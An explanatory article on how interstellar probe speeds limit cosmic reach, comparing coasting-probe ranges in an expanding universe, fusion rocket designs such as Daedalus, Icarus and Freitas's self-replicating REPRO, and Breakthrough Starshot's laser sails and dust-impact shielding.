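# Achievable Speeds of Interstellar Probes and Their Effect on Cosmic Colonization

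## How a probe's speed limits the distance it can reach

Nobody has yet launched an interstellar probe, an uncrewed spacecraft built to travel to another star, but engineers and physicists have published designs since the 1970s. Their proposed cruise speeds, the speeds at which the probes would coast, range from about 12% to 99% of the speed of light (c, roughly 300,000 km/s). Project Daedalus, a British study of a fusion rocket, proposed 12%, and Breakthrough Starshot, a plan for sails pushed by laser light, aims for 20%. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) studies how a civilisation could reach other galaxies with self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from local material. It considers speeds of 50%, 80% and 99%.

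All of these speeds are far beyond what spacecraft have reached so far. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, is leaving the Solar System at about 17 km/s, or 0.006% of c. At that speed, it would take about 75,000 years to reach the distance of the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, which is 4.25 light-years away. The Parker Solar Probe briefly reaches about 190 km/s at its closest approach to the Sun. Even if it could keep that speed on the way out, the trip would take 6,700 years. The same journey takes 35 years at 12% of c, 21 years at 20%, and a little over four years at 99%.

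### One galaxy and the space beyond it

Within a galaxy, a slower speed only delays a probe's arrival. The Milky Way's disc is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a probe could cross it in about 830,000 years at 0.12c or about 100,000 years at 0.99c. Both times are tiny compared with the Galaxy's age of around ten billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that even fairly slow ships that stopped to settle along the way could fill the disc in 50 million to one billion years.

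The same holds for the Milky Way's near neighbours. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies in the Local Group, and the expansion of the universe does not pull bound objects apart. But a probe must still reach escape speed to leave the Milky Way, which Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts at about 0.2% of c, or 600 km/s, from Earth's position.

The nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group is NGC 300, about six million light-years away, according to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2022). NGC 300 and everything farther away will eventually recede from the Milky Way for good, so a probe that is too slow for its target will never arrive, however long it travels.

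Cosmologists describe the expansion of the universe with the scale factor, a, which is the size of any large region of space relative to its size today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the distances between unbound galaxies have doubled. Comoving distance is ordinary distance divided by a. A galaxy that moves only with the expansion therefore stays at the same comoving distance, which equals its distance today. This makes comoving distance the natural measure for working out which galaxies a probe can reach.

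Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even light can reach only a limited distance. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026) defines the event horizon as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Ord calculates this distance as 16.5 billion light-years, or 5.06 gigaparsecs (Gpc; one gigaparsec is a billion parsecs, or 3.26 billion light-years). Many galaxies now lie beyond the horizon but are still visible in telescopes, because the light arriving from them left long ago, when they were much closer. The reachable universe is the region that something departing today could ever reach. For anything slower than light, it is a smaller sphere inside the event horizon.

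### Why a coasting probe loses speed

A probe launched at half the speed of light gets about a quarter as far as light does, rather than half as far, because a coasting probe slows down relative to the galaxies around it even though no force acts on it.

Suppose a probe leaves the Milky Way at speed v and later passes a galaxy that cosmic expansion is carrying away from us at speed w in the same direction. For speeds well below c, an observer in that galaxy sees the probe pass at v − w. The next galaxy out is receding faster, so an observer there measures an even lower speed. Adding up these small losses shows that the probe's speed relative to the galaxies it passes falls as 1/a, where a is the scale factor of the universe.

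Near the speed of light, the rule applies to momentum instead. *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* (Heyl 2013) shows that γv multiplied by the scale factor stays constant for a body moving freely through an expanding universe, where γ is the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²). This factor is close to 1 at low speeds and grows without limit as v approaches c, so a very fast probe can lose much of its momentum with little loss of speed. Light also loses momentum, but its wavelength stretches while its speed stays the same.

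The expansion also stretches the distances that the probe has yet to cross. When the scale factor a is 2, covering one comoving light-year means travelling two real ones. Light's comoving speed therefore falls as 1/a, but a slow probe also loses speed as space expands, so its comoving speed falls as 1/a². In the far future the scale factor will double about every 12 billion years. During each doubling a slow probe will cover only a quarter of the comoving distance it covered during the previous one, so the total comoving distance it can cover is finite, even over endless time.

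### Reach at different speeds

Adding up the probe's progress from today to the infinite future gives its maximum comoving distance, χ:

χ = (c/H₀) ∫₀¹ p₀u du / [√(1 + p₀²u²) √(Ωₘu³ + Ω_Λ)]

The variable u is 1/a, so it falls from 1 today to 0 in the infinite future. The launch speed v determines p₀ = γv/c, the probe's initial momentum per unit of mass. H₀ is the present expansion rate, and Ωₘ and Ω_Λ are the shares of the universe's energy in matter and in dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration. The fraction p₀u/√(1 + p₀²u²) is the probe's speed, as a fraction of c, when the scale factor is 1/u.

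Armstrong and Sandberg used H₀ = 71 km/s per megaparsec, Ωₘ = 0.27 and Ω_Λ = 0.73. They took these values from *A Map of the Universe*, by Gott, Jurić and colleagues, which used satellite measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. With these values, c/H₀ is 4.22 Gpc.

A probe launched at 0.5c has a Lorentz factor of 1.155, so p₀ is 0.577. After about ten billion years, the scale factor reaches 2, the probe's momentum has halved to 0.289, and it passes the galaxies around it at 0.28c. By then it has covered 0.90 Gpc, and it covers only another 0.34 Gpc in all the time that remains. The full integral is 0.294, and multiplying by 4.22 Gpc gives 1.24 Gpc, the distance Armstrong and Sandberg report.

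| Launch speed | p₀ | Maximum comoving distance | Bright galaxies within it | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12c | 0.12 | 0.28 Gpc | about 1.3 million | calculated from the formula |
| 0.2c | 0.20 | 0.47 Gpc | about 6 million | calculated from the formula |
| 0.5c | 0.58 | 1.24 Gpc | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 0.8c | 1.33 | 2.33 Gpc | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
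| 0.99c | 7.02 | 4.09 Gpc | 4.13 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| c (light) | – | 4.74 Gpc | about 6.4 billion | calculated from the formula |

Increasing a probe's launch speed from 0.12c to 0.99c multiplies the distance it can reach by about 15. Since volume grows as the cube of distance, the number of galaxies within reach grows by a factor of about 3,000. Even going from 0.8c to 0.99c, an increase of less than a quarter, multiplies the number of galaxies by more than five. A probe launched at 0.99c starts with so much momentum that it would still be moving at about 0.7c some 30 billion years from now.

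The galaxy counts in the calculated rows assume the same density as Armstrong and Sandberg's counts, about one bright galaxy per cube 4.1 megaparsecs on a side. This matches the spacing Gott and colleagues give for galaxies above a standard reference brightness, a class that includes the Milky Way. Scaling the counts by volume is reasonable even at 0.12c, because probes at that speed can reach about 900 million light-years, and Ord says matter looks roughly evenly spread on scales above about 300 million light-years. Ord counts about 20 billion galaxies within light's reach, including small ones. The choice of which galaxies to count changes every row by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison between speeds.

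For a slow object leaving at 0.1c, *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (Loeb, 2022) gives a maximum distance of 260 megaparsecs, while the formula above gives about 230. Most of the difference arises because Loeb treats the expansion as purely exponential from today onwards, which understates how fast space is expanding now. Loeb also estimates that getting past the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, takes more than 0.01c, a hundred times the speed of the chemical rockets flown so far.

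These distances are upper limits. A probe sent to the edge of its range would take infinitely long to arrive, so in any finite time probes could reach somewhat fewer galaxies than lie within that range.

These distances also depend on the cosmology. Ord's figures use newer satellite data, which give an expansion rate of about 68 km/s per megaparsec and slightly more matter. With these values, the farthest distance light can reach increases by 7%, from 4.74 to 5.06 Gpc, and the volume within it by about a fifth. Coasting probes gain nearly as much. The expansion rate, H₀, is in dispute, since measurements of nearby objects give a higher value than the microwave background does. Every distance in the table is inversely proportional to H₀, so raising it by 1% reduces the reach by 1% and the number of reachable galaxies by 3%.

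A change in dark energy would matter far more. The formula assumes that dark energy's density never changes, but Davis notes recent hints, from exploding stars and the large-scale distribution of galaxies, that it may vary with time. The effect depends on the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. According to Ord, any steady value between −1 and −1/3 would still leave only a finite number of galaxies within reach, but above −1/3 the limit would disappear. Below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms. Even while a limit remains, the reach could be much greater than in the standard case. In Heyl's calculation, a traveller could get to galaxies whose light has stretched 84-fold on its way here if the ratio were −0.6, compared with 2.7-fold in the standard case. Current measurements put the ratio near −1,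 so the table is a fair guide for now. The differences between its rows are much larger than the disagreement over H₀.

### Stopping to re-accelerate

The expansion of the universe reduces a probe's momentum as it travels. A probe can make up for this loss by stopping at a galaxy along the way, building a new launcher and sending a new probe onward at the original speed, which resets the momentum to p₀. A flyby probe cannot do this because it passes its target without slowing down.

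According to *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a probe launched once at 0.5c reaches 1.24 Gpc. Stopping every billion years to re-accelerate raises that to 2.31 Gpc, and the limit with continuous re-acceleration is 2.36 Gpc. A modest number of stops therefore provides nearly all of the benefit. At 0.8c, stopping every billion years increases the distance by 60%, compared with 61% in the limit.

In the limiting case, a probe never loses speed, and only the stretching of space limits its reach, as it does for light. The distance it can reach is then light's reach multiplied by the probe's speed as a fraction of c, and the volume is proportional to the cube of its speed. At 0.5c, the probe can reach almost seven times as many galaxies as it could with a single launch. At 0.12c, the distance roughly doubles and the number of galaxies rises more than eightfold, while at 0.99c, where there is little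 speed to recover, the number rises by only about half. Way stations therefore help slow probes most in proportion, but probes at 0.99c can still reach about 560 times as many galaxies as probes at 0.12c, compared with about 3,000 times as many with single launches.

Armstrong and Sandberg had argued for direct flights, partly because a zig-zag course between galaxies wastes time while the expansion of the universe puts more of them out of reach. But in Sandberg's later calculation, detours would have to lengthen the path by 86% to cancel the gain from stopping, for a probe travelling at 0.5c. Suitable stopping places also seem close enough together. Sandberg suggests spacings of around 100 megaparsecs, the typical size of the great voids between galaxies, and a probe at 0.5c covers about 150 megaparsecs in a billion years. Each station needs only modest resources, because it has to launch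 just one probe, plus spares against losses on the next leg. The calculation leaves out the risk that a station fails, which accumulates over a long chain of stops.

The other way to keep up speed would be continuous thrust. Heyl calculated that the crew of a rocket accelerating at one Earth gravity could cover 99% of the greatest possible distance in about a century of their own time. But the speeds are so extreme that even a perfect rocket, with pure light as its exhaust, would have to start out some 30 billion times heavier than it would be at top speed. Slowing down again would at least square that factor, to more than 10²⁰, which makes way stations much more plausible.

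Olson applies the same idea to a whole civilisation. If every newly settled galaxy launches probes towards all the galaxies within some range, the frontier advances at a nearly constant comoving speed. Its final radius is that speed, as a fraction of light speed, multiplied by the distance light can reach. At a frontier speed of 0.26c, new colonies in half of the final volume would be too far away for their signals ever to reach the home galaxy. At 0.5c, the share is 70% by Olson's formula.

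The launch date matters much less than differences in speed of this size. Ord estimates that the volume within reach shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, or three galaxies a year. Waiting ten million years therefore reduces the total by only about 0.2%, and waiting a billion years reduces it by about 20%. A civilisation that could launch at 0.5c today, and expected to achieve 0.8c after a billion years of further work, would still reach several times as many galaxies by waiting.

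## Fusion rockets: Project Daedalus and Freitas's self-replicating probe

A fusion rocket joins light atomic nuclei together and expels the hot products from its engine. It carries all of its fuel, so its speed depends on the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

v = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here v is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is its exhaust velocity (the speed at which it expels burnt fuel), m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after the burn, and m₀/m₁ is the mass ratio. Fuel burned early must also push the remaining fuel, so each further gain in speed multiplies the launch mass. A rocket needs a mass ratio of 2.7 to reach its exhaust velocity, 20 to reach three times that velocity, and 148 to reach five times.

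In *Reaching the Stars in a Century using Fusion Propulsion*, Mahon (2018) treats a mass ratio of about 20 as the practical limit, because a rocket beyond that would consist almost entirely of fuel. The Saturn V Moon rocket had a ratio of about 12.7. At a ratio of 20, a rocket can reach roughly three times its exhaust velocity. With hydrogen and oxygen, the most energetic chemical fuel in use, it would reach about 13 km/s and take nearly 100,000 years to get to Proxima Centauri.

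Close to the speed of light, the equation becomes:

v = c tanh[(vₑ/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is always less than 1, so the rocket never reaches c. Tanh nearly equals its argument when the argument is small, so at 12% of c the correction lowers the speed by only half a percent.

A rocket that must stop at its target also has to accelerate its braking fuel to cruise speed. If reaching a given speed takes a mass ratio of R, reaching it and then stopping takes R². The table uses the relativistic equation with an exhaust velocity of 10,000 km/s, roughly that of Project Daedalus.

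| Cruise speed | Mass ratio for a flyby | Mass ratio with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05c | 4.5 | 20 |
| 0.12c | 37 | 1,400 |
| 0.2c | 440 | 190,000 |
| 0.5c | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

With this exhaust, a mass ratio of 20 gives about 10% of c for a flyby and 5% for a probe that stops. Dividing the rocket into stages and dropping each one when it is empty can raise these speeds somewhat, because the engines no longer push its mass.

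### Project Daedalus

Between 1973 and 1978, volunteers from the British Interplanetary Society, led by Alan Bond, designed a probe for a flyby of Barnard's Star, 5.9 light-years away. They wanted to know whether current or near-future technology could send a spacecraft to another star within a human lifetime. Their ship would weigh about 54,000 tonnes at launch, including 50,000 tonnes of fuel and a 450-tonne payload.

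The fuel is a mixture of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) and helium-3 (a light form of helium). An electromagnetic gun fires frozen pellets of it, two to four centimetres across, into a reaction chamber, where electron beams compress and heat each pellet until its nuclei fuse. A magnetic field then directs the resulting plasma backwards. The engine repeats this 250 times a second. According to *Project Icarus* (Long, Obousy and colleagues, 2009), the flight would use about 30 billion pellets.

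The exhaust velocity depends on how much of each pellet burns. Fusing deuterium with helium-3 turns about 0.4% of their mass into energy. If all the fuel fused and all the energy went into the exhaust, it would leave at about 26,500 km/s, or 8.8% of c. The Daedalus team calculated that only 17.5% of the fuel would burn in the first stage and 13.3% in the second. Exhaust velocity varies with the square root of the energy released, so these fractions give at most about 11,100 and 9,700 km/s. The team's design values are slightly lower, at 10,600 and 9,210 km/s.

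The first stage of the crewless Daedalus burns for just over two years and takes the ship to 7.1% of c. The ship then drops that stage, and the second burns for 1.8 years and takes it to about 12% of c, or 36,000 km/s. It then coasts for 46 years. As it nears the star, it releases up to 18 smaller probes to pass close to any planets. Neither the ship nor the probes slow down, and at this speed a probe covers the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about 70 minutes. The main ship collects the data and sends them home, using the bowl of its second-stage engine as a radio dish. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, puts the whole programme at 80 years: 20 for development, 50 for the flight and ten for transmitting the results.

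The planned speed is consistent with the rocket equation. Centauri Dreams' *Remembering Project Daedalus* (2006) gives the masses from a paper by Bond and his colleague Anthony Martin. The first stage carries 46,000 tonnes of fuel and has a mass of 1,690 tonnes when its engine stops; the second carries 4,000 tonnes of fuel and ends at 980 tonnes. The first burn therefore reduces the ship's mass from 52,670 to 6,670 tonnes, a ratio of 7.9, and adds 7.3% of c. The second reduces it from 4,980 to 980 tonnes, a ratio of 5.1, and adds 5.0%. The total is 12.3%, slightly more than the design speed, partly because this calculation leaves out the fuel tanks that the ship discards partway through each burn.

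The arithmetic is sound if the engine works. Its first stage would put about 40 terawatts into the exhaust, roughly twice the rate at which humanity uses energy. Researchers have since abandoned its method of ignition, which used electron beams. In a reader's comment on the Centauri Dreams article, a physicist who had worked on electron-beam fusion said the main reason was "fuel pre-heat", in which the beams warmed the fuel too early and made it harder to compress. The first stage would also produce around 10²⁴ neutrons a second, because some deuterium nuclei would fuse with each other instead of with helium-3. Neutrons carry no charge, so a magnetic field cannot steer them away from the ship.

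Fuel supply is the other large assumption. Daedalus needs about 30,000 tonnes of helium-3, which is very rare on Earth. The team proposed extracting it from Jupiter's atmosphere over 20 years with robotic factories hanging from hot-air balloons. Long and colleagues point out that helium-3 makes up only about 45 parts per million of the giant planets' atmospheres and that Jupiter's escape velocity is 59.5 km/s. Uranus, at 21.3 km/s, would be an easier source, though much farther away. The Daedalus report placed the project in "a solar system-wide society", so its near-future technology assumes a large industry already exists in space.

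### Project Icarus and the state of fusion propulsion

In 2009, members of the Society and the Tau Zero Foundation, a group that promotes interstellar flight, began a successor study called Project Icarus. They kept fusion as the main source of thrust but required the probe to slow down at its target and to arrive within a century. Long (2009), announcing the study in *Icarus*, assumed a maximum cruise speed of 0.3c. That was very ambitious. Even if every nucleus of a deuterium and helium-3 mixture fused, a flyby at 0.3c would need a mass ratio of about 33, and stopping would need about 1,100.

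Firefly, one of the project's most developed designs, reaches 4.7% of c. It weighs 23,550 tonnes with fuel, has an exhaust velocity of 12,000 km/s and carries a payload of 150 tonnes. Its mass ratio of about ten allows a total change in speed of around 9% of c, half of which it needs for braking. According to Mahon, Firefly would accelerate for ten years, coast for 85 and brake for five before entering orbit around Alpha Centauri. Project Longshot, a study by the US Naval Academy and NASA in the late 1980s, also proposed a speed of about 5% of c for a probe that would orbit a star in that system. The two designs use different engines, but both speeds are close to the table's value for a stopping probe with a mass ratio of 20.

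Firefly's designers replaced the electron beams with a Z-pinch, in which a strong electric current runs through the plasma and creates a magnetic field that squeezes it. They also chose deuterium alone as fuel, which removes the need to mine Jupiter but produces far more neutrons. The ship has an open frame so that most of this radiation escapes into space, but its radiators still account for 1,600 of its 2,200 tonnes of dry mass. Laboratory machines have reached five million amperes only briefly, whereas the pinch needs such a current continuously for years, at a power of about 1.2 terawatts. The engine would have to recover that power from its own exhaust, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this or shown that a burning plasma would stay stable in such a pinch for years.

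Swinney (2018), in *Project Icarus*, lists several other designs, most of which also burn only deuterium and so have the same waste heat problem. Because fusion is difficult, some participants suggested sails pushed by beams instead.

Fusion research has advanced since then. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered two megajoules of energy to a fuel pellet, which released about three megajoules through fusion. No laboratory had achieved such a gain before. But the pellet contained deuterium and tritium, the easiest mixture to ignite, and the facility's shots come hours apart. Daedalus would have to ignite a pellet every four milliseconds, and each would have to release at least 50,000 times as much energy from a fuel that is harder to ignite.

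Work on fusion engines for spacecraft is at an earlier stage. Space Daily's *NASA has awarded Helicity Space an early-stage grant* (2026) reports that NASA is funding a feasibility study of the Helicity Drive, an unproven concept for a pulsed fusion engine that its developers say could take a crew to Mars and back in under four months. The British company Pulsar Fusion lists its electric and chemical engines as operational and its fusion engine as in development. A four-month return trip to Mars requires average speeds of tens of kilometres per second, about a thousandth of what Daedalus needs.

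### Freitas's self-replicating probe

A flyby probe visits one star and is then of no further use for settlement. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) adapted Daedalus into REPRO, a probe that would stop at its target and build a copy of itself. He aimed to show that such a machine is plausible and left the detailed engineering open.

REPRO's payload is about 1,000 tonnes, roughly twice that of Daedalus, so Freitas doubled the rest of the ship as well, to 107,000 tonnes. He used this doubled Daedalus only to slow the probe down, and added a lower stage to accelerate it. Daedalus weighs about 100 times as much as its payload, and he applied the same ratio to the 107,000-tonne upper stage to get a launch mass of 10.7 million tonnes (1.07 × 10¹⁰ kg). REPRO has the same cruise speed as Daedalus, 12% of c, but is about 200 times as heavy, almost entirely because it has to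 stop.

Freitas's single lower stage, which provides all the acceleration, would fall short of 12% of c. It burns ten million tonnes of fuel and leaves about 660,000 tonnes, a mass ratio of 16, which yields 9.8% of c at the exhaust velocity of Daedalus's first stage. Daedalus reaches 12% with two stages. Dividing Freitas's fuel and structure between two stages would also be enough to reach 12%, so his estimate of the total mass is still reasonable.

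After braking, REPRO enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package called SEED. This contains robots that mine and refine ore, make parts and assemble them, as well as two small balloon factories that collect fuel from the planet. SEED spends its first 500 years making more equipment like itself, doubling in mass roughly every 52 years until it is a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory can then build and fuel one new REPRO every 500 years.

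Fuel and rare metals account for much of this time. One REPRO needs about six million tonnes of helium-3, which 21 full-sized balloon factories would take five centuries of continuous work to produce. Freitas expected each balloon to last about 19 years, so the main factory would have to build 560 of them. Its miners would dig up nearly four tonnes of ore a second, about two-thirds of it to obtain enough molybdenum, a heat-resistant metal used in the engines.

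Freitas assumed manufacturing technology about ten times better than that of 1980. To allow for wear, he scaled up the supply of spare parts planned for Daedalus, which was meant for a 50-year flight. SEED and its factory must work unattended for a thousand years. Errors could also build up from one copy to the next. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that faulty replicators might spread out of control. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that designers could protect the replicators' instructions against errors, much as engineers already protect electronic data.

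### How fast a settled region grows

Each probe must build its successor before settlement can advance, so the frontier moves more slowly than the probes. If probes travel at speed v between stars a distance d apart, and each takes time T to launch its first copy, the frontier's average speed is d/(d/v + T).

A 10-light-year journey at 0.12c takes 83 years. On Freitas's schedule, the first copy leaves 1,000 years after arrival, so the frontier moves 10 light-years in 1,083 years, or about 0.009c. Doubling the cruise speed raises this by only 4%. If a probe could launch a copy 500 years after arriving, the frontier would move 10 light-years in 583 years, or about 0.017c, and doubling the cruise speed would add about 8%. Faster manufacturing therefore helps much more than faster flight. Even at 0.009c, settlers would cross the Milky Way's disc in about 11 million years.

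Building time matters less over longer distances. At 0.12c, travelling 120 light-years takes a thousand years, as long as the building does. A flight of six million light-years to NGC 300 would take 50 million years or more, making the building time negligible.

Replication is also a poor choice for nearby stars. In *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) compared one replicating probe and its descendants with a home civilisation that builds an ordinary probe every ten years. At 0.1c, ordinary probes that each visit one star explore faster up to about 1,000 stars, or 100 light-years. Ordinary probes that each visit many stars remain competitive for longer, but replicating probes are faster in searches of more than a million stars. Such searches extend beyond about 1,000 light-years and last more than 10,000 years.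 Changing the speed to 0.01c or 0.5c hardly affected which strategy was better. Cutting the replication time to a tenth increased the number of stars explored by a factor of 10 to 100.

Much slower probes could still explore the Galaxy if they replicated. In *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales*, Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching (2012) simulated a single probe visiting a million stars at 0.003% of c, about half the speed of Voyager 1. It took 45 billion years. Slingshots, in which a probe gains speed by swinging past a moving star, cut this to 400 million years. Slingshots would not help Daedalus or REPRO, because the gain becomes negligible above about 1% of c, when a probe passes a star too quickly for gravity to bend its path much.

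Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, repeated the experiment with replicating probes and 200,000 stars. Replication cut the exploration time from about ten billion years to between five and ten million without slingshots, and from 100 million years to about one million with them. Extrapolating to the whole Galaxy, they estimated exploration times of around 100 million years without slingshots and ten million with them.

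The first of those estimates is too low. The simulated stars fill a cube about 190 light-years wide, which a probe at 0.003% of c needs about six million years to cross, so the replicating fleet was already exploring about as fast as its probes could fly. Crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years at that speed would take 3.3 billion years, however many probes took part. The slingshot estimate is more plausible, because those probes reach about 1% of c, fast enough to cross the disc in ten million years. Both figures also leave out building time, because the modelled probes gather material in flight and copy themselves without delay. Building time matters little for the slowest probes. At 0.003% of c, a hop of 10 light-years takes over 300,000 years, so even Freitas's thousand years of construction would add only 0.3%. Replicating probes slower than Voyager 1 could therefore cross the Milky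 Way in well under half its present age.

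## Laser sails and dust damage: Breakthrough Starshot

A laser sail is a thin reflective sheet pushed by light from a fixed laser. The probe carries no propellant, so the rocket equation does not apply to it. One laser can launch many probes.

A light beam of power P delivers momentum at a rate of P/c. A mirror that sends the light straight back receives twice that, so the force on it is up to 2P/c. This is only 6.7 billionths of a newton per watt, as Bailer-Jones (2026) notes in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*. A fast sail therefore needs a very powerful laser and very little mass.

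The American physicist Robert Forward proposed interstellar laser sails in 1962. Parkin (2018), in *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model*, describes Forward's 1984 design, a one-tonne metal sail 3.6 km wide. A 65-gigawatt (GW) laser with a main optic 1,000 km across would have taken three years to push it to 0.11c. Metal absorbs so much light that a stronger beam would have overheated the sail. In 1986 Forward switched to dielectrics, insulating materials that absorb over 100,000 times less, so a much more intense beam could push a much smaller sail. Breakthrough Starshot, which the investor Yuri Milner announced in 2016, builds on this idea and would push a one-gram payload to 0.2c in about ten minutes.

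### Reaching a fifth of light speed

If 100 GW of light falls on a perfect mirror that weighs one gram including its payload, the force is 667 newtons, about the weight of an adult, and the acceleration is 68,000 times Earth's gravity. At that rate the sail would reach 0.2c in 90 seconds. But the force weakens as the sail speeds up, because photons reach it less often and with less energy. At 0.2c the force is two-thirds of its initial value, and reaching that speed takes just under two minutes.

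Parkin, the project's systems director, modelled a more realistic craft. Its sail is 4.1 metres wide and reflects 70% of the light. The craft weighs 3.6 grams, including its one-gram payload. It initially accelerates at 14,900 times Earth's gravity and reaches 0.2c after nine minutes, when it is 20 million kilometres away.

The acceleration has to be this high because laser beams spread with distance. Bailer-Jones considers a one-megawatt laser, about the most powerful that can run for long periods, pushing a ten-gram sail. By the time the sail reached 0.01c, it would be 45 times the Earth–Sun distance away, and the beam from a ten-metre telescope would be hundreds of kilometres wide. Even with Parkin's laser array, which is 2.7 km across, less than a fifth of the light hits the sail at the end of the acceleration.

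Heat limits how hard the laser can push. Parkin allows the sail to reach 625 K and assumes that it absorbs one part in 100 million of the light. At that temperature, such a thin sail can radiate 87 watts per square metre, which limits the beam to 8.7 GW per square metre. The laser has to run below full power for the first three minutes to stay within this limit. If the sail absorbed ten times as much light, the cheapest workable array would cost four times as much.

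Parkin's model minimizes the cost of reaching a chosen speed by varying laser power, array size and sail size. For 0.2c, the array costs $8.0 billion, including $3.1 billion for energy storage, $2.8 billion for optics and $2.0 billion for lasers. The electricity for each launch costs only $6 million. Physics allows higher speeds, but 0.2c is a compromise that keeps the flight to about 20 years and the budget below $10 billion. The table gives the model's results for the same one-gram payload at other speeds.

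| Cruise speed | Peak laser power | Array diameter | Sail diameter | Cost of array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 70 GW | 1.3 km | 3.0 m | $2.3 billion |
| 0.2c | 200 GW | 2.7 km | 4.1 m | $8.0 billion |
| 0.4c | 800 GW | 6.2 km | 5.3 m | $38 billion |
| 0.9c | 24,000 GW | 35 km | 9 m | over $700 billion |
| 0.99c | 320,000 GW | 119 km | 11 m | $11 trillion |

The cost at 0.9c includes only optics and lasers, at the same prices. The power needed for 0.99c is about 16 times humanity's total energy use. Near light speed, the beam loses most of its energy to redshift and the sail becomes much harder to accelerate, so at 0.99c each watt of laser power accelerates the sail about 70,000 times less than at the start.

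All these costs assume lasers at one cent per watt, a ten-thousandth of the price when Parkin wrote. The physicist James Benford, who led Starshot's sail team, estimates in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) that prices must still fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

A heavier payload travels more slowly, but speed falls only as the fourth root of mass if the sail's mass grows in proportion to the payload's. The sail's diameter then grows as the square root of the mass, so the beam stays on it for a proportionally longer distance. Acceleration falls in inverse proportion to the mass, and speed squared is proportional to acceleration times distance. In *A Roadmap to Interstellar Flight* (2016), the paper that persuaded Milner to back the project, the physicist Philip Lubin calculates that an array able to send a gram-scale wafer at 0.26c could send 100 kg at about 0.015c. By the same rule,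 it could send the 443-tonne factory package from Freitas's self-replicating probe at only about 0.0018c.

### The state of the project

In the current design, a hundred million small lasers combine to produce a single 100 GW beam. Their light waves must stay in step across the whole array even though the atmosphere constantly distorts them. Benford calls this the greatest technical challenge and puts the array's size and power about five orders of magnitude beyond present capabilities. Laboratory teams have combined tens of lasers.

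The sail must also stay on the beam without help. By the end of the launch, a signal takes 134 seconds to travel to the sail and back, too long to correct a drift that can ruin the launch within milliseconds. A suitably shaped sail can correct itself, because the light pushes it back towards the centre of the beam. Experimenters have shown this with a five-centimetre carbon cone on a microwave beam. Flat sails, which are easier to make, can do the same if fine gratings on their surface scatter some light sideways. Engineers have so far assembled silicon nitride, the leading sail material, only into millimetre-scale structures.

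Starshot has been on hold since 2024. *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* (Scientific American, 2025) reported that Milner had promised $100 million but that only about $4.5 million was spent. Lubin's group received less than $200,000 over eight years. Benford replied in March 2026 that the first phase had met its aim of finding out whether any obstacle ruled the idea out. He estimated its cost at $25 million, pointing to 30 contracts and about 50 papers. The project has published neither its grants nor its final report, so outsiders cannot verify the cost. The two accounts are closer on the engineering than their titles suggest. Benford says the main problems have credible solutions on paper, which experiments must still confirm.

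### Gas and dust at 0.2c

The probe has to cross more than four light-years of thin gas and dust. At 0.2c, each gram it hits delivers 1.9 × 10¹² joules, as much energy as about 450 tonnes of TNT, but the grains are very small. *Calculations of Particle Bombardment due to Dust and Charged Particles* (Long, 2023) uses 3 × 10⁻¹³ grams as a typical grain mass, and such a grain delivers about half a joule. A rare grain of a billionth of a gram would deliver about 1,800 joules, similar to the energy of a rifle bullet.

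By Long's figures, about 35,000 typical grains would hit each square centimetre of the probe's front on the way to Alpha Centauri. A needle-shaped probe two millimetres wide would take about 1,100 hits, or one a week. Long's total is 107 because of an error in converting square centimetres to square millimetres. A larger craft flying edge-on, with 0.08 square metres of exposed rim, would take a weaker hit every three seconds, according to *Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026).

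In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016) calculated what these collisions would do to quartz and graphite. Hydrogen and helium, which make up nearly all the gas, mostly warm the material. Heavier atoms such as oxygen and iron can leave permanent tracks a few nanometres wide, where the solid briefly melts or its atoms shift out of place. A track forms only if the atom deposits enough energy per nanometre, and graphite's threshold is more than three times that of quartz. Faster atoms deposit less energy per nanometre, so hardly any tracks form in graphite above 0.15c. In quartz, the tracks reach a depth of about 0.1 mm.

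Dust does far more harm, because a grain delivers billions of heavy atoms to one spot at once. The impact vaporises material, leaving a small crater, and melts the material around it. Hoang and colleagues calculate that at 0.2c, dust would erode about 0.5 mm of quartz or 0.7 mm of graphite, and melt quartz to a depth of 3 mm and graphite to 1 mm. These depths assume the lowest measured amount of gas along the route and a proportional amount of dust. With the highest measured amount of gas, they would be about three times as great.

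Hoang and colleagues therefore recommend a needle-shaped craft behind 1–3 mm of graphite. Long uses a different method and gets 1.4–3 mm for most of the materials he considered, while Bailer-Jones suggests about a centimetre. *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets* (2025) estimates that a centimetre-thick aluminium shield for a craft one centimetre wide would weigh two grams, or more than ten with its supports, which is far too much for Starshot. But the craft's width matters more than these differences in thickness, because even a centimetre of graphite weighs only 0.07 grams on a needle two millimetres wide.

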